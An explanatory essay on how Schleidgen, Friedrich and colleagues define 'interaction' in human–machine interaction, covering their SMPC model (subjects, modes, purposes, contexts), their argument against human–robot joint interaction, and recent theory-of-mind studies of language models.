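# Sebastian Schleidgen and coauthors on what "interaction" means between humans and machines

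## The authors, their project and the problem with the word "interaction"

Human–machine interaction (HMI) refers both to people's dealings with machines and to the field that studies them. Examples include a patient checking her pulse on a wristband and a nursing-home resident stroking a robot seal. Engineers, social scientists and philosophers all use the word "interaction" for such cases, often without defining it.

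Two papers from a research group at the FernUniversität in Hagen, Germany's public distance-teaching university, examine the word "interaction". Sebastian Schleidgen, Orsolya Friedrich, Selin Gerlek, Galia Assadi and Johanna Seifert published *The concept of "interaction" in debates on human–machine interaction* in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* on 2 September 2023. They ask what "interaction" means in the disciplines that debate HMI, and answer with the SMPC model, which specifies an interaction by its subjects, modes, purposes and contexts. In *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics* (2022), Schleidgen and Friedrich had asked a narrower question, whether a human and a robot can do something together in the sense that two humans can. They concluded that, for the time being, it is not legitimate to say that they can.

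These are different kinds of answer. A scheme for sorting the uses of a word is equally useful to people who regard robots as partners and people who regard them as appliances. The 2022 paper, however, takes a side and draws moral conclusions from it.

### The group in Hagen

Friedrich, who holds doctorates in medicine and philosophy, became a professor in Hagen in May 2019 and began leading the group that summer, according to LMU Munich's page *Orsolya Friedrich*. She has also led an international project on brain–computer interfaces, devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine, according to her University of Oxford profile. The German Research Foundation (Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, DFG) has funded the group since 2019 through its Emmy Noether Programme, which pays for early-career researchers to lead their own teams.

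In the DFG project description, *Interaction in Human-Machine Interaction*, the researchers set out to determine what the interaction in HMI is, what is new about it, and what follows for individuals and society. They look for the novelty under the themes of control, relation and information. The description is brief, but examples are easy to supply. A brain implant that adjusts its own stimulation raises a question of control, since neither the patient nor the doctor decides on each change. Someone who grows attached to a care robot has a kind of relation to it that nobody has to a wheelchair. A sleep-tracking app may collect information about its users that they never meant to give.

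The group draws its four examples from medicine: self-tracking technologies, HMI based on artificial intelligence, neurotechnologies and social robots. (Engineers build social robots to deal with people through speech, gesture, gaze and the like. One example is Paro, a robot seal that care homes use with elderly residents.) The group explains in FernUniversität in Hagen's *Human-Machine Interaction* that it chose medicine because the changes there are especially radical. New devices unsettle the traditional understanding of the relationship between physician and patient, and some bring patient and technology so close that the group speaks of a possible "fusion". The researchers expect most of their results to apply to HMI outside medicine too.

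Ethical questions about HMI usually come up separately: privacy in one debate, responsibility for a machine's errors in another, attachment to robots in a third. The researchers hypothesize that a focus on interaction connects these questions, because they all stem from the "depth dimensions" of interaction. They also hope that this focus will make some vague public worries about machines more precise.

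The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and it fits a little awkwardly with what the group later published. If "interaction" means one thing when an engineer describes a fitness tracker and another when a philosopher describes a care robot, the shared word is no evidence of a shared phenomenon, and the questions might be as unconnected as they look. To find out, someone would have to describe what the interaction consists of in each case and then compare the two. The 2023 article supplies a tool for describing it.

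The group's other work follows the grant's plan fairly closely. The FernUniversität in Hagen lists the group's papers on AI-based self-tracking of the mind (2021) and, from 2022, on "intelligent" neurotechnologies, social robots that imitate humans, and how exchanging information with machines can change people's values. In 2023 Friedrich, Seifert and Schleidgen edited *Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, a 369-page collection of essays in German published by Brill mentis. According to its subtitle, it covers the conceptual, social and ethical implications of new relationships between humans and technology. Friedrich and Schleidgen also edited a special issue of the journal *Ethik in der Medizin* that year, on artificial intelligence in medicine and nursing.

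An earlier workshop gives a better idea of where the interest in the concept came from. In March 2021 the group and FernUniversität in Hagen's research unit on digital culture held *On Humans and Machines*, where Schleidgen moderated the opening panel on what is new in HMI. The organisers asked whether the "information paradigm", roughly the view that people and machines deal with each other by processing and exchanging information, can still fully describe the newest forms of HMI. They offered several alternatives for discussion, including postphenomenology, a philosophical approach to how technologies shape human experience. Schleidgen and Friedrich returned to this question in the 2022 paper and rejected a purely informational account of communication.

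### Joint action and the terms around it

The 2022 paper is about joint action, a demanding kind of interaction. Researchers in psychology and robotics use the term when two or more individuals coordinate their actions in space and time to change something in their surroundings, as when two people carry a sofa down a staircase. Schleidgen and Friedrich adopt from the psychologist Natalie Sebanz and her colleagues a list of three abilities on which joint action among humans depends. In the sofa example, the carriers must share a representation of the task (the sofa goes to the van, and it has to turn at the landing). Each must predict what the other will do, for instance that the one walking backwards will slow down before the turn. Each must also combine the predicted effects of the other's movements with the effects of their own to keep the sofa from hitting the wall.

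Prediction of this sort requires mutual understanding, meaning that each party must grasp enough of the other's mental states, such as intentions, reasons and feelings, to foresee what the other will do. The understanding need only cover what matters for the task, so the carriers don't need to know each other's politics. Schleidgen and Friedrich find it widely undisputed that joint action requires mutual understanding, though philosophers debate what else it requires, particularly the role of shared intentions and joint attention. They prefer the term "joint interaction" to "joint action" because such understanding itself rests on various kinds of interaction between the parties.

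The word "mutual" sets two conditions, that the human understands the robot and that the robot understands the human.

People readily believe that they meet the first. Anthropomorphism is the human tendency to attribute human traits to things that are not human, as when someone says that a robot vacuum cleaner stuck under a chair is "confused". It includes attributing knowledge, character and attitudes to such things, as well as responding to a human-like face or voice. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, describe how social robotics uses this tendency. Roboticists work with two triggers, human-like looks and self-driven movement or behaviour. Their basic hypothesis is that strong realism in either one is enough for people to experience the robot as a social agent. The vacuum cleaner doesn't look human, so it seems "confused" only because of its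 movement. Human-like looks are the riskier trigger for a designer, because a robot with a very human face that moves in the wrong way can abruptly become disturbing, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley.

The second condition is that the robot understands the human. To meet it, engineers have tried to build an artificial theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Suppose a man leaves his keys in a drawer and his daughter moves them to a shelf while he is out. An onlooker with a theory of mind expects him to open the drawer, because he still believes the keys are there. Schleidgen and Friedrich observe that most robotic approaches concentrate on predicting human intentions and actions statistically. A robot arm might learn in this way to predict which tool a worker will reach for next, and be right nearly every time. One of the main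 questions the paper's argument depends on is whether such accurate prediction amounts to understanding the worker.

Two further terms come from ethics. A moral subject is a being that can bear responsibility, and a moral patient is a being to which others can owe something. A nurse who gives a wrong dose is a moral subject because it makes sense to hold her responsible. A newborn baby is only a moral patient, because adults owe it care but can't hold it responsible for what it does. Most adults are both, and a hammer is neither. These terms matter to a debate about interaction because people tend to infer, when a robot is called a partner in a joint interaction, that it is a social agent with responsibilities of its own or a claim to be treated in a certain way.

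### The complaint about the word

Most human-machine interaction (HMI) is nothing like carrying a sofa, but people still call it interaction. Schleidgen and colleagues begin their abstract by saying that the concept of interaction is central to debates on HMI, yet is vague and ambiguous, and that people understand it differently both within and between the disciplines involved. They say this makes it hard to debate reasonably the questions that HMI raises in ethics, politics, engineering and the sciences.

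Vagueness and ambiguity are separate faults. A vague word has borderline cases. It is unclear, for example, whether a man who sets off a shop's automatic door by walking past interacts with the door. An ambiguous word has more than one meaning, so two speakers can each be clear and still misunderstand each other. A manufacturer might tell a care home that residents "interact" with its robot for forty minutes a day. The engineer who compiled the figure may mean that the touch sensors registered contact for that long, while a resident's son may think his mother has forty minutes of company. If the two then argue about whether the robot relieves loneliness, they can agree on every measurement and still not resolve their disagreement.

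The complaint predates the article. In *What is interaction?*, Hornbæk and Oulasvirta (2017) called the term "surprisingly confused" in human–computer interaction, the neighbouring field that studies how people use computers, and found few attempts to define it directly. But they did find well-developed concepts of interaction in the literature, among them interaction as dialogue, transmission, optimal behaviour, embodiment and tool use. Each concept has its own vocabulary, which Reeves and Beck (2019) set out in *Talking about interaction*.

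When a nurse sets the rate on an infusion pump, researchers who think of interaction as dialogue look at turns and feedback, as when the nurse keys in a number and the display shows it back for confirmation. Those who think of it as transmission measure how much information gets from nurse to pump and how much noise corrupts it on the way. Those who study optimal behaviour weigh the benefits and drawbacks of what the nurse does, such as the seconds saved by skipping a check. Researchers interested in embodiment also consider the situation, including the gloves and the crowded ward. Those who think of interaction as tool use see the pump as something that amplifies the nurse's skill as long as it works.

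Now suppose the patient gets the wrong dose. Poor feedback, a garbled entry and a sensible shortcut under time pressure are three different explanations, and each implies that different people should have acted otherwise. Hornbæk and Oulasvirta say more generally that the concepts differ in scope and in how they construe the causal relationships between human and computer. This is the most useful part of their paper for an ethicist, since judgements of responsibility depend on judgements of cause.

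In *What do we mean by "interaction"?*, published two years later, Hornbæk, Mottelson and colleagues (2019) searched 35 years of papers from CHI, the field's best-known conference. They extracted 53,568 occurrences of "interaction" from 4,604 papers, nearly twelve per paper, and sorted the 2,668 different words that modified it. They showed that use of the term was growing and diversifying. These counts are better evidence of variety than of confusion, since "touch interaction" and "voice interaction" may well use the noun in the same sense for two kinds of device.

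Two papers from 2026 make a stronger case, because their definitions of interaction conflict outright. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) rejects the dictionary's requirement that interaction be reciprocal, arguing that it leaves out important cases of one-way influence. Under its own definition, an interaction occurs as soon as an AI system's output influences a person's perception, interpretation, judgement or action, or a person's input influences the system. *Socioduality* (2026), by contrast, treats interaction as a relational process. To analyse it, a researcher has to show how one party's response became part of the conditions under which the other made its next move, and not just list what each produced. If software in a trial marks a shadow on a scan and the radiologist changes the diagnosis, that is an interaction under the clinical-trials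 definition, even if nothing goes back to the software. An analyst working from *Socioduality* would want the sequence of exchanges before saying much about interaction.

Reeves and Beck see no need to fix this, because they think "interaction" has been "usefully underdefined". Researchers say that a person interacts when tapping a touch screen, posting on social media, being followed by a geolocation system or hiring a city bicycle, and competent readers understand each use from the paper's topic and its authors' home discipline. Reeves and Beck admit that confusion sometimes occurs, but they doubt that defining the word further would prevent it, and they fear that doing so would restrict later work. They also don't want the field to abandon the word for newer concepts, since interaction is one of the few interests that its scattered communities still share.

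This is a persuasive account of how specialists read each other, but it is less convincing for the debates that Schleidgen and colleagues have in mind, which cross from engineering into ethics and politics. The resident's son does not know the discipline of whoever compiled the forty-minute figure, so he lacks the context that would settle the meaning for a colleague. The SMPC model also does not have to impose a single definition, a remedy that Reeves and Beck resist. Under the model, the word keeps its many senses and speakers specify which one they mean. Reeves and Beck might still object, since they are wary even of catalogues that only put the existing senses in order. The answer to them will depend on how much the four specifications help in an actual dispute.

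## Four questions that specify an interaction

Someone who uses the SMPC model specifies an interaction's subjects (who or what takes part), modes (how they deal with each other), purposes (what the interaction is for) and contexts (the setting in which it happens). Schleidgen and colleagues name these four dimensions in their abstract but don't define them there, so the explanations below are one reading of them, and the examples are not theirs.

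### Subjects, modes, purposes and contexts

People can have different subjects in mind when they talk about the same interaction. When a patient has a brain implant that adjusts its own stimulation, a neurologist may think of two subjects, the patient and the implant. A lawyer may add the manufacturer, whose staff can change the implant's software remotely. They may not notice this difference, because both would say that the patient interacts with the device.

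People can also agree on the list but disagree about what qualifies something to be on it. An engineer may count anything that receives a signal and sends one back as a subject, while a philosopher may require a being that acts for its own reasons. Wilson, Natali and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination*, try to avoid this problem in their work on clinical decisions. They do not call an algorithm a "partner" or "teammate", because such words risk humanising it prematurely, and they reserve agency, intent and accountability for people. Yet the first dimension of their framework is "participating agents", which include algorithms, so even they have trouble finding a neutral word.

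Some researchers would object to drawing up the list. Reeves and Beck describe a tendency in the field of human–computer interaction towards "dispensing" with the concept of interaction. Alex Taylor, for instance, complains that the concept ties researchers to a binary of human and machine and to the interface between them, and the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek suggests that "mediation" may serve designers better. Someone who wears a hearing aid, for example, hears her friends through it, so describing her as interacting with the hearing aid leaves out most of what is going on. The SMPC model has no obvious place for a machine that people use to interact with something else, though a speaker could mention it under modes.

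The mode of an interaction can vary a great deal while the subjects stay the same. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) use the example of entering text in their textbook chapter *Introduction to interaction*. Researchers can treat typing as transmission or as dialogue, as they can with the nurse's infusion pump. They can also study autocorrect as automation, since person and software share the task, or the social norms for emojis as practice. Research on transmission covers seconds, while research on practice covers weeks to years. Two people could therefore report opposite findings about "interaction with phone keyboards" without contradicting each other.

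Timing also matters in another way, which Wilson and colleagues treat as a separate dimension called "temporal patterning". Some clinical protocols have the doctor reach a judgement before seeing the algorithm's advice, and others show the advice first. Both count as interaction, but we can tell what the doctor would have thought alone only under the first protocol. A speaker who uses the SMPC model has to remember to specify this order under modes.

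Purposes differ because people want different things from an interaction. A care-home manager may buy a robot seal so that residents sleep better, while a resident strokes it because she misses her dog. If she still sleeps badly, the manager will think the interaction has failed, but the resident won't. All the theories of interaction covered in *Introduction to interaction* assume that people have goals. A computer can also pursue an objective, for example when it corrects what it has flagged as a typo, but people may disagree about whether that counts as a purpose.

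An interaction may also have no settled purpose to write down. According to *What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* (2025), the goal of a human interaction often stays indeterminate until the parties have arrived at it together, which leaves them room to compromise. They can guess the goal beforehand or reconstruct it afterwards. A patient might come about a sore knee and end up discussing whether to retire, so an answer filled in under "purposes" before the appointment would have been wrong. The model is therefore probably easier to apply to machines with one job than to open-ended conversation.

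Speakers are most likely to leave out the context, since each takes their own for granted. A step counter on a runner's wrist and the same device in an employer's health scheme have similar subjects and identical modes, but the employee may not feel free to take it off. There is some evidence that researchers' concepts also depend on their settings. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026), an overview of ten earlier reviews, found that researchers conceptualise human–AI interaction differently across domains. Six of the ten reviews concerned healthcare, so the evidence for other fields is weaker.

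### A patient and a chatbot

Suppose that a woman has had headaches for four days and describes them to a chatbot on her health insurer's website. (This example is invented.) The chatbot replies that it is sorry to hear this, puts some questions to her and advises her to see a doctor within the week. An engineer at the insurer says that she operated a tool. A nurse who reads the transcript says that she had a partner in conversation. Both of them say that she "interacted" with the chatbot, and they might fill in the four dimensions like this:

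| | The engineer: a tool | The nurse: a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | The woman, who acts, and a program that she acts on | The woman and the chatbot, each addressing the other |
| Modes | She enters data and reads the output | They take turns, and each responds to what the other has said |
| Purposes | To find out how soon she needs a doctor | To work out what is troubling her, which may change as they talk |
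| Contexts | An online service that sorts patients by urgency | A consultation, with the expectations she has from visits to her doctor |

Suppose the headaches were an emergency and the advice was wrong. On the engineer's description, this raises the same ethical questions as any medical device. Did the company test it on enough patients? Did the wording of a question lead her to leave out that she had stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets? Did the insurer explain what the service could not do? Responsibility lies with the company and the insurer, and perhaps partly with her, if she ignored clear instructions. The expression of sympathy is a matter of style, which the engineer might judge by whether it gets more people to finish the questionnaire.

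On the nurse's description, the chatbot's sympathy is an assertion that may be false, which raises a question of deception. The woman may also tell an interaction partner things she would never enter in a form, such as how much she drinks, and expect discretion. If she mentions in passing that her husband has just moved out, one can ask whether the chatbot owed her a follow-up question, which one wouldn't ask about a form. It also makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot itself could bear responsibility unless one accepts this description.

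Some answers don't depend on which description we use. The advice was wrong either way, and the insurer has a record of her headaches. But the word "partner" risks drawing attention to the two parties in the conversation and away from the company that built the machine.

The two columns can be compatible. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* has separate categories for AI as a tool and AI as a collaborator, and a reviewer can tick both for the same trial. Similarly, the engineer could be right about who answers for the error and the nurse about how the woman experienced the exchange. The SMPC model helps them see that they disagree mainly about the subjects, and that their dispute about sympathy follows from this. To settle who is right, they still need an argument about what a chatbot can do and what a partner must be able to do.

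### Where interaction begins

The four dimensions also fit a carpenter using a hammer. The subjects are the carpenter and the hammer, the mode is gripping and swinging, the purpose is to drive in a nail, and the context is a half-built roof. The four questions don't rule this out as an interaction unless "subject" already means something that can act. That would be a threshold, and it would need a separate defense. Other definitions do set thresholds, some much stricter than others.

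In *What is interaction? Are there different types?* (2009), Dubberly, Haque and Pangaro start from the feedback loop, the standard model in human–computer interaction. A person has a goal, acts on the computer, reads the result, compares it with the goal and acts again. But James Watt's governor for the steam engine has the same structure. It narrows the steam valve when the wheel turns too fast and opens it again when the wheel slows down. Haque therefore proposes a stricter test, based on a system's transfer function, the rule that links its input to its output. The system interacts only if this rule can change. If the rule is fixed, the system only reacts, like a supermarket door that opens when someone steps on the mat or a link that opens a web page when someone clicks on it.

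The article sorts systems into three kinds. Linear systems turn input into output, self-regulating systems pursue a goal set from outside, and learning systems revise their goals based on the results of their actions. These can be paired in six ways, ranging from two linear systems, which only react, to two learning systems, which converse, can choose whether to respond, and can agree on goals. In 2009 Dubberly and colleagues described much of computer use as a learning system (the person) interacting with a linear one (the computer), because the user learns how the computer works but the computer learns nothing about the user.

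A symptom checker with a fixed script belongs in that class, however kind its wording. A chatbot built on a language model is harder to place. The woman's earlier messages affect how it answers the same words later, which looks like a changing rule, but one could equally say that the rule is fixed and takes the whole conversation as its input. The article is also not quite consistent about its own threshold. Its closing list of the varieties of interaction includes "reacting to another system", which covers the supermarket door even though the door fails the test.

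*Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* sets a far lower threshold. A minimal interaction occurs when a person perceives an AI system's output or the system detects a person's input, even if nothing visible follows. A doctor who notices a warning has interacted with the system even if she does nothing or deliberately dismisses it, but a doctor who fails to notice it probably has not.

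Such a low threshold makes sense for people who want to trace one-way influence on medical decisions, but it also means that anyone who reads a poster written by a language model is interacting with an AI system. *Introduction to interaction* instead ties interaction to mutual influence. On this view, saying that pressing a button triggers a command isn't a theory of interaction, because it leaves out how the button's design affects the pressing.

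Some philosophers grade human–machine dealings instead of setting a single cutoff. They ask whether human and machine share a goal, and whether people have foreseen everything the machine may do. Coordination involves no shared goal, as when a robot vacuum cleaner steers around a cat. In collaboration, human and machine work towards a goal that a human has set, and the machine stays within what its designers foresaw. Cooperation is similar, except that the machine can do things its designers did not foresee. The fourth grade, social partnership, is open only to conscious beings. A hammer falls below all four grades because it has no control over anything and so doesn't count as an agent.

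These distinctions fit the SMPC model fairly well. A shared goal belongs under purposes, the machine's room for manoeuvre under modes, and consciousness under subjects. This is useful because terms for human-AI relations are multiplying. *The Changing Nature of Human-AI Relations* (2025), a review of the terminology in 658 publications, describes a shift from "interaction" to "collaboration". It warns of the "jingle" fallacy of assuming that one word must stand for one thing, and the "jangle" fallacy of assuming that two words must stand for two things. If a hospital starts calling its software a collaborator instead of a tool, staff can ask which of the four answers has changed, though sometimes none will have.

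Reeves and Beck recommend something similar, but without a table. Their approach, which they call "therapeutic" after Wittgenstein, is to look at how people use a word in particular cases. Their example is "interrupt". A push notification, a friend's message and a police officer in the street can all interrupt someone, but in different senses. They want researchers to accept such differences and learn from them, and they would probably prefer the conversation between the engineer and the nurse to the table. A patient listener could have reached the same point by asking the nurse what she meant by "partner". The advantage of four fixed questions is that they cover points nobody might otherwise have thought to ask about. In the chatbot case, the question about context brings up expectations that might not be clear from the transcript alone.

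### Uses of the model

A limited search found no works that cite or apply the SMPC model, and one of its five authors has since used a different scheme. *ADMIRE* (Manzeschke, Assadi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a workshop tool that helps developers bring out their hidden assumptions about people and machines. It does not cite the 2023 article and uses a borrowed scale with four types of relation: use, operation, interaction and coaction. People who use a tool keep control of it, while people who operate a machine hand over operational control. Interaction starts only when they also hand over strategic control and negotiate about priorities. Coaction means acting within technical systems. By this standard, the woman with the headaches was probably operating the chatbot, as the engineer said.

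Little is known about how well such schemes work in practice, but two small tests offer some evidence. For the clinical-trials framework, two human reviewers and six language models used the same categories to classify 15 trials from their registry records. They had difficulty establishing the order of events and the degree of human oversight because the records were often unclear about both. They agreed least on arrangements in which a human oversees what the AI does and those in which a human decides first and then considers the AI's output. Both arrangements matter a good deal for responsibility. Users of the SMPC model would have the same difficulty with modes if they worked from similar documents.

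Manzeschke and colleagues tried their tool in four settings, two before the technology was finished or on the market and two afterwards. They asked the teams questions such as how the system should react to certain human actions and which reactions would be undesirable. They report that the workshops led to a more nuanced understanding of the human–machine relationship, though they were judging their own tool. They also ran into the problem that Schleidgen and colleagues complain of. Engineers understood at once what a "use-case diagram" was, but people from outside engineering did not.

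## Why Schleidgen and Friedrich deny that humans and robots jointly interact

Schleidgen and Friedrich do not number the steps of their argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Two parties can jointly interact only if they understand each other well enough for the task at hand.
2. A human and a robot can therefore jointly interact only if the human understands the robot and the robot understands the human.
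3. Human-like design does not give people an understanding of robots, because it leads them to project their own traits onto the machine.
4. The main theories of understanding don't help either. One makes understanding implausibly simple, another leaves open what it would mean for robots, and the rest demand so much that it is questionable whether robots can comply.
5. Lowering the standard for robots alone is unacceptable on moral and ethical grounds.
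6. So it is not legitimate, at least for the time being, to speak of joint interaction between humans and robots.

The third and fourth steps are about what people and machines can do. The fifth depends on ethical arguments against proposals such as asymmetric sociality, in which one party lacks the capacities of a full agent.

A simple task helps to test them. Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*, imagine a person and a robot facing each other across a table and stacking four blocks in a fixed order, with a pyramid on top. Each can reach only some of the blocks. One can steady the stack while the other adds to it, and if a block falls out of one partner's reach, the other can place it or hand it back. Each may be unsure whether the other wants the same result, who should do what and when, and how much of this is common knowledge. Two people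 share a lot of background that reduces these uncertainties, but a person and a robot can assume much less.

### The one-way relation

Roboticists try to make robots understandable by giving them human means of communication, and some robots also contain a model of emotions, usually taken from a psychological theory. Schleidgen and Friedrich accept that such features make people more willing to cooperate with a robot, but they doubt that this willingness amounts to understanding.

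Suppose the robot pauses with a block in its gripper, and the woman opposite thinks it is worried that the stack will fall. Her idea of worry comes from her own experience, and she would have thought the same if a slow processor had caused the pause. We can therefore learn about her from this thought, but not about the robot. Schleidgen and Friedrich call this a "one-way relation". They also report the psychologist Sherry Turkle's concern that designs that invite such thoughts promote an illusion of understanding a robot's states of mind. They conclude that anthropomorphism misleads people when designers exploit it, not that it is always a mistake.

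But projection alone can't be the problem. According to simulation theory, which Schleidgen and Friedrich discuss later in the paper, people understand one another by working out what they would feel in the other's place and attributing that feeling to the other. If the woman did this with a human partner who really was worried, she would understand him, because he would have the worry she attributes to him. So the objection needs a further premise, that robots lack the states people project onto them. That is plausible for a robot with a slow processor, but the fact that people project states onto it doesn't show that it lacks them.

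People also don't project all the time. Wrede, Vollmer and Krach describe how people switch between "playing along" with a robot and treating it as a technical device, and propose that breakdowns in the interaction cause the switch. If the robot keeps missing the white block, the woman may start thinking about its camera instead of its worries, and she will then probably predict its behaviour better. Clodic and colleagues mention a related proposal to train people to use robots, as we do with other devices, because people's intuitions about what a robot can perceive or do are often wrong.

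Schleidgen and Friedrich could answer that knowing about a camera isn't understanding a partner, because by "understanding" they mean grasping mental states. But partners need that grasp to predict each other, and if the woman can predict the robot from its engineering, she has what she needs to stack blocks with it. And if the robot has no mental states, she fails the human half of the condition by definition, however well she knows the machine.

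### Four accounts of understanding

To find out what real understanding would require, Schleidgen and Friedrich start from the communication theorist Robert Craig's list of seven traditions in his field. They examine two, the cybernetic and the phenomenological, and then turn to theories of how people understand each other's minds.

The cybernetic tradition goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon and others. In Shannon's model, a sender selects a message, and communication succeeds if the receiver can reproduce it exactly or approximately. A robot meets this standard when it records a spoken command correctly. Shannon deliberately left out meaning because it depends on the people involved and he wanted a quantity he could measure. Schleidgen and Friedrich therefore find the model too reductive to account for human understanding.

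An example from *What's So Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?* supports them. Developers of an AI assistant for manufacturing asked a worker to show the camera a bearing. He hesitated and asked whether they didn't already know what a bearing looked like. He had demonstrated his task to the cameras many times, and nobody had told him that the developers were now training a new system that needed pictures of objects. The message reached him intact, but he didn't understand what they wanted. The engineers interviewed for the same paper nonetheless tended to describe people and AI systems as senders and receivers, so this sender-receiver model is still influential.

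Phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, offers two opposing ideas of communication. Its founder, Edmund Husserl, emphasised what communicating individuals have in common, and some writers see his influence in the assumption that social robots are better when they resemble humans in form and behaviour. Emmanuel Levinas held that another person always remains partly beyond our comprehension, and that this difference is why we need to communicate at all. Critics of social robotics who follow Levinas argue that a robot with a human face only reflects people's own thoughts back to them.

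Schleidgen and Friedrich don't say what a robot would need on Levinas's view, because they think nobody has worked this out. Perhaps human–robot communication calls for a completely different approach. They set his view aside as too speculative to answer their question. It would also be an awkward basis for denying that robots can be partners, since Levinas thinks people don't fully understand each other either.

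Theory-theory and simulation theory are rival explanations of theory of mind. According to theory-theory, people rely on a tacit psychological theory, whose principles connect mental states with perceptions, behaviour and other mental states. For example, someone who wants to finish the stack and believes that the red block comes next will reach for the red block. Its supporters disagree about whether people learn this theory or are born with a mental module that contains it. According to simulation theory, people can consult their own reactions, so they don't need such principles.

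A robot would need either the theory or the ability to simulate. Schleidgen and Friedrich add, following the philosopher Anna Strasser, that it would need a wide range of complex mental states, including desires and emotions. It would also have to recognise when its partner wants or fears something, not only when she has noticed the block. They call these "fairly high standards" and say that meeting them remains a challenge for designers.

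Schleidgen and Friedrich treat simulation theory and theory-theory together, which makes theory-theory look more demanding than it is. A simulator may need something like fear to simulate fear, but a theorist only needs to know how frightened people behave, just as a doctor can diagnose a migraine without having had one. If theory-theory is right, a machine that has learned enough about human behaviour might meet its requirements without feeling anything.

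Shaun Gallagher, a philosopher of mind, rejects the idea that mental states are hidden and that we have to infer them. He argues that thinking is partly a matter of speech, gesture and facial expression, which get their meaning from a social setting. We can therefore see a partner's hesitation in the way her hand hovers over the stack, and hear her belief when she says that the blue block comes next. As Schleidgen and Friedrich read him, a robot could jointly interact if it could take part in such exchanges, but to do so it would have to be "embodied and enactive" in the same sense as humans. An enactive being makes sense of the world by acting in it. They say it is an open question whether engineers can build such a robot.

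### From doubt to denial

Schleidgen and Friedrich conclude that humans and robots may cause events together, but that joint interaction between them is currently "only seemingly possible". The woman and the robot both contribute to the finished pyramid, much as a baker and an oven both contribute to a loaf, but they do not build it together in the way two people would.

The premises are weaker than this conclusion. Schleidgen and Friedrich show that it is questionable or open whether robots can meet the conditions of the demanding theories, but doubt about whether a condition holds isn't evidence that it fails. If people shouldn't assert what they have no good reason to believe, this doubt may be enough to show that we should not yet speak of joint interaction. But by the same rule, we shouldn't assert that joint interaction is impossible, and Schleidgen and Friedrich say that it is "for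 the time being, not possible". To support that claim, they would have to show that existing robots lack what the theories require. They could have made a reasonable case for this in 2022, when, as they note, most approaches only predicted human intentions and actions statistically. Their denial is therefore easiest to defend as a judgement about the robots of that time, and the phrase "for the time being" supports this reading.

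The argument also works by elimination, so it needs a complete list of candidates. Schleidgen and Friedrich say that almost all of Craig's seven traditions could be used to analyse human–robot interaction, but they examine only the two that seemed most relevant.

They do not consider an alternative from sociology. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, draws on research into how people make their actions understandable to one another in conversation and other encounters. When someone in a corridor raises a hand, the movement becomes a greeting only when the other person waves back, rather than having a fixed meaning that the other person must decode. On this view, people produce social understanding by responding to each other, and a robot would mainly need to be good at starting, sustaining and repairing an exchange. If the robot reached for a block and the woman pulled her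 hand back, the robot could treat this as an objection and wait, without a model of what she was thinking.

Jung is close to Gallagher, whom the paper cites, but does not require robots to be embodied exactly as humans are. The proposal is still mostly a research programme. Jung says that existing systems of this kind handle only specific tasks, such as a lane change or a handover, and accepts that theory of mind remains valuable in some situations. But the proposal shows that one can reject the assumption that partners must grasp each other's mental states and still not reduce communication to Shannon's signals.

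### Machines that track beliefs

Schleidgen and Friedrich published their paper in October 2022, before language models became the basis for agents that plan and act. Debate about whether these models have theory of mind began soon afterwards. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests designed for children without being trained to, and other researchers quickly disputed the strong form of the claim.

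Newer tests are harder to pass by luck. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) study questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. If all three saw the cake move and knew that the others had seen it, a model can answer from that one event without working through the nested beliefs. The researchers found that only 2.5% of the hardest questions in one earlier benchmark needed a separate event for each layer of belief. They wrote 1,000 questions that all do. GPT-6 Sol answered 92% correctly when the question concerned one person's belief and 62% when it concerned a belief about a belief. The average for four leading models fell from 73.5% with one layer to 20% with four.

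The low scores on deep nesting are weak evidence about joint interaction, because people struggle too. Human participants, who couldn't reread the stories, correctly answered about 9% of the questions with four or five layers. People who can't answer such questions can still stack blocks. The results for one or two layers matter more to Schleidgen and Friedrich's premise that the robot must understand the human, and the best model does fairly well on those questions.

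Models can also use beliefs about others to predict them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 2,099 AI agents and 251 people played two games against computer opponents. In one, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players, but several other models earned much less. In the other, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to its opponent's sophistication and did better than people.

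But these were contests. Clodic and colleagues point out that fighters, too, have to anticipate each other's moves. They add that joint action also requires a shared goal and an understanding of how both parties' actions contribute to it. This gives Schleidgen and Friedrich a good reason to deny that prediction is sufficient for joint interaction, and a more specific one than their complaint about statistics.

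Acting on someone's beliefs is a further skill, and the evidence on it is mixed. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to create beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending the characters in and out of rooms. For instance, to make a character believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, a model has to get the character out of the room before moving the clock. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants, though its results varied more with the setting than theirs did.

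*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for AI agents that had to work together in a simulated house. Each agent had private information, couldn't enter some rooms and could send only a few messages. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, yet on average they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about what their teammates knew. In one case an agent opened a fridge and never told the teammates who needed to know. The zero is partly due to the design, since new tasks were modelled mostly on ones that leading models had already failed, but there is still a gap between what the models knew and what they did. The two studies' results probably differ because Slater and colleagues' characters only watch what happens, while teammates in a house act, wait for information and have limits of their own.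 Stacking blocks with a partner is more like working with those teammates.

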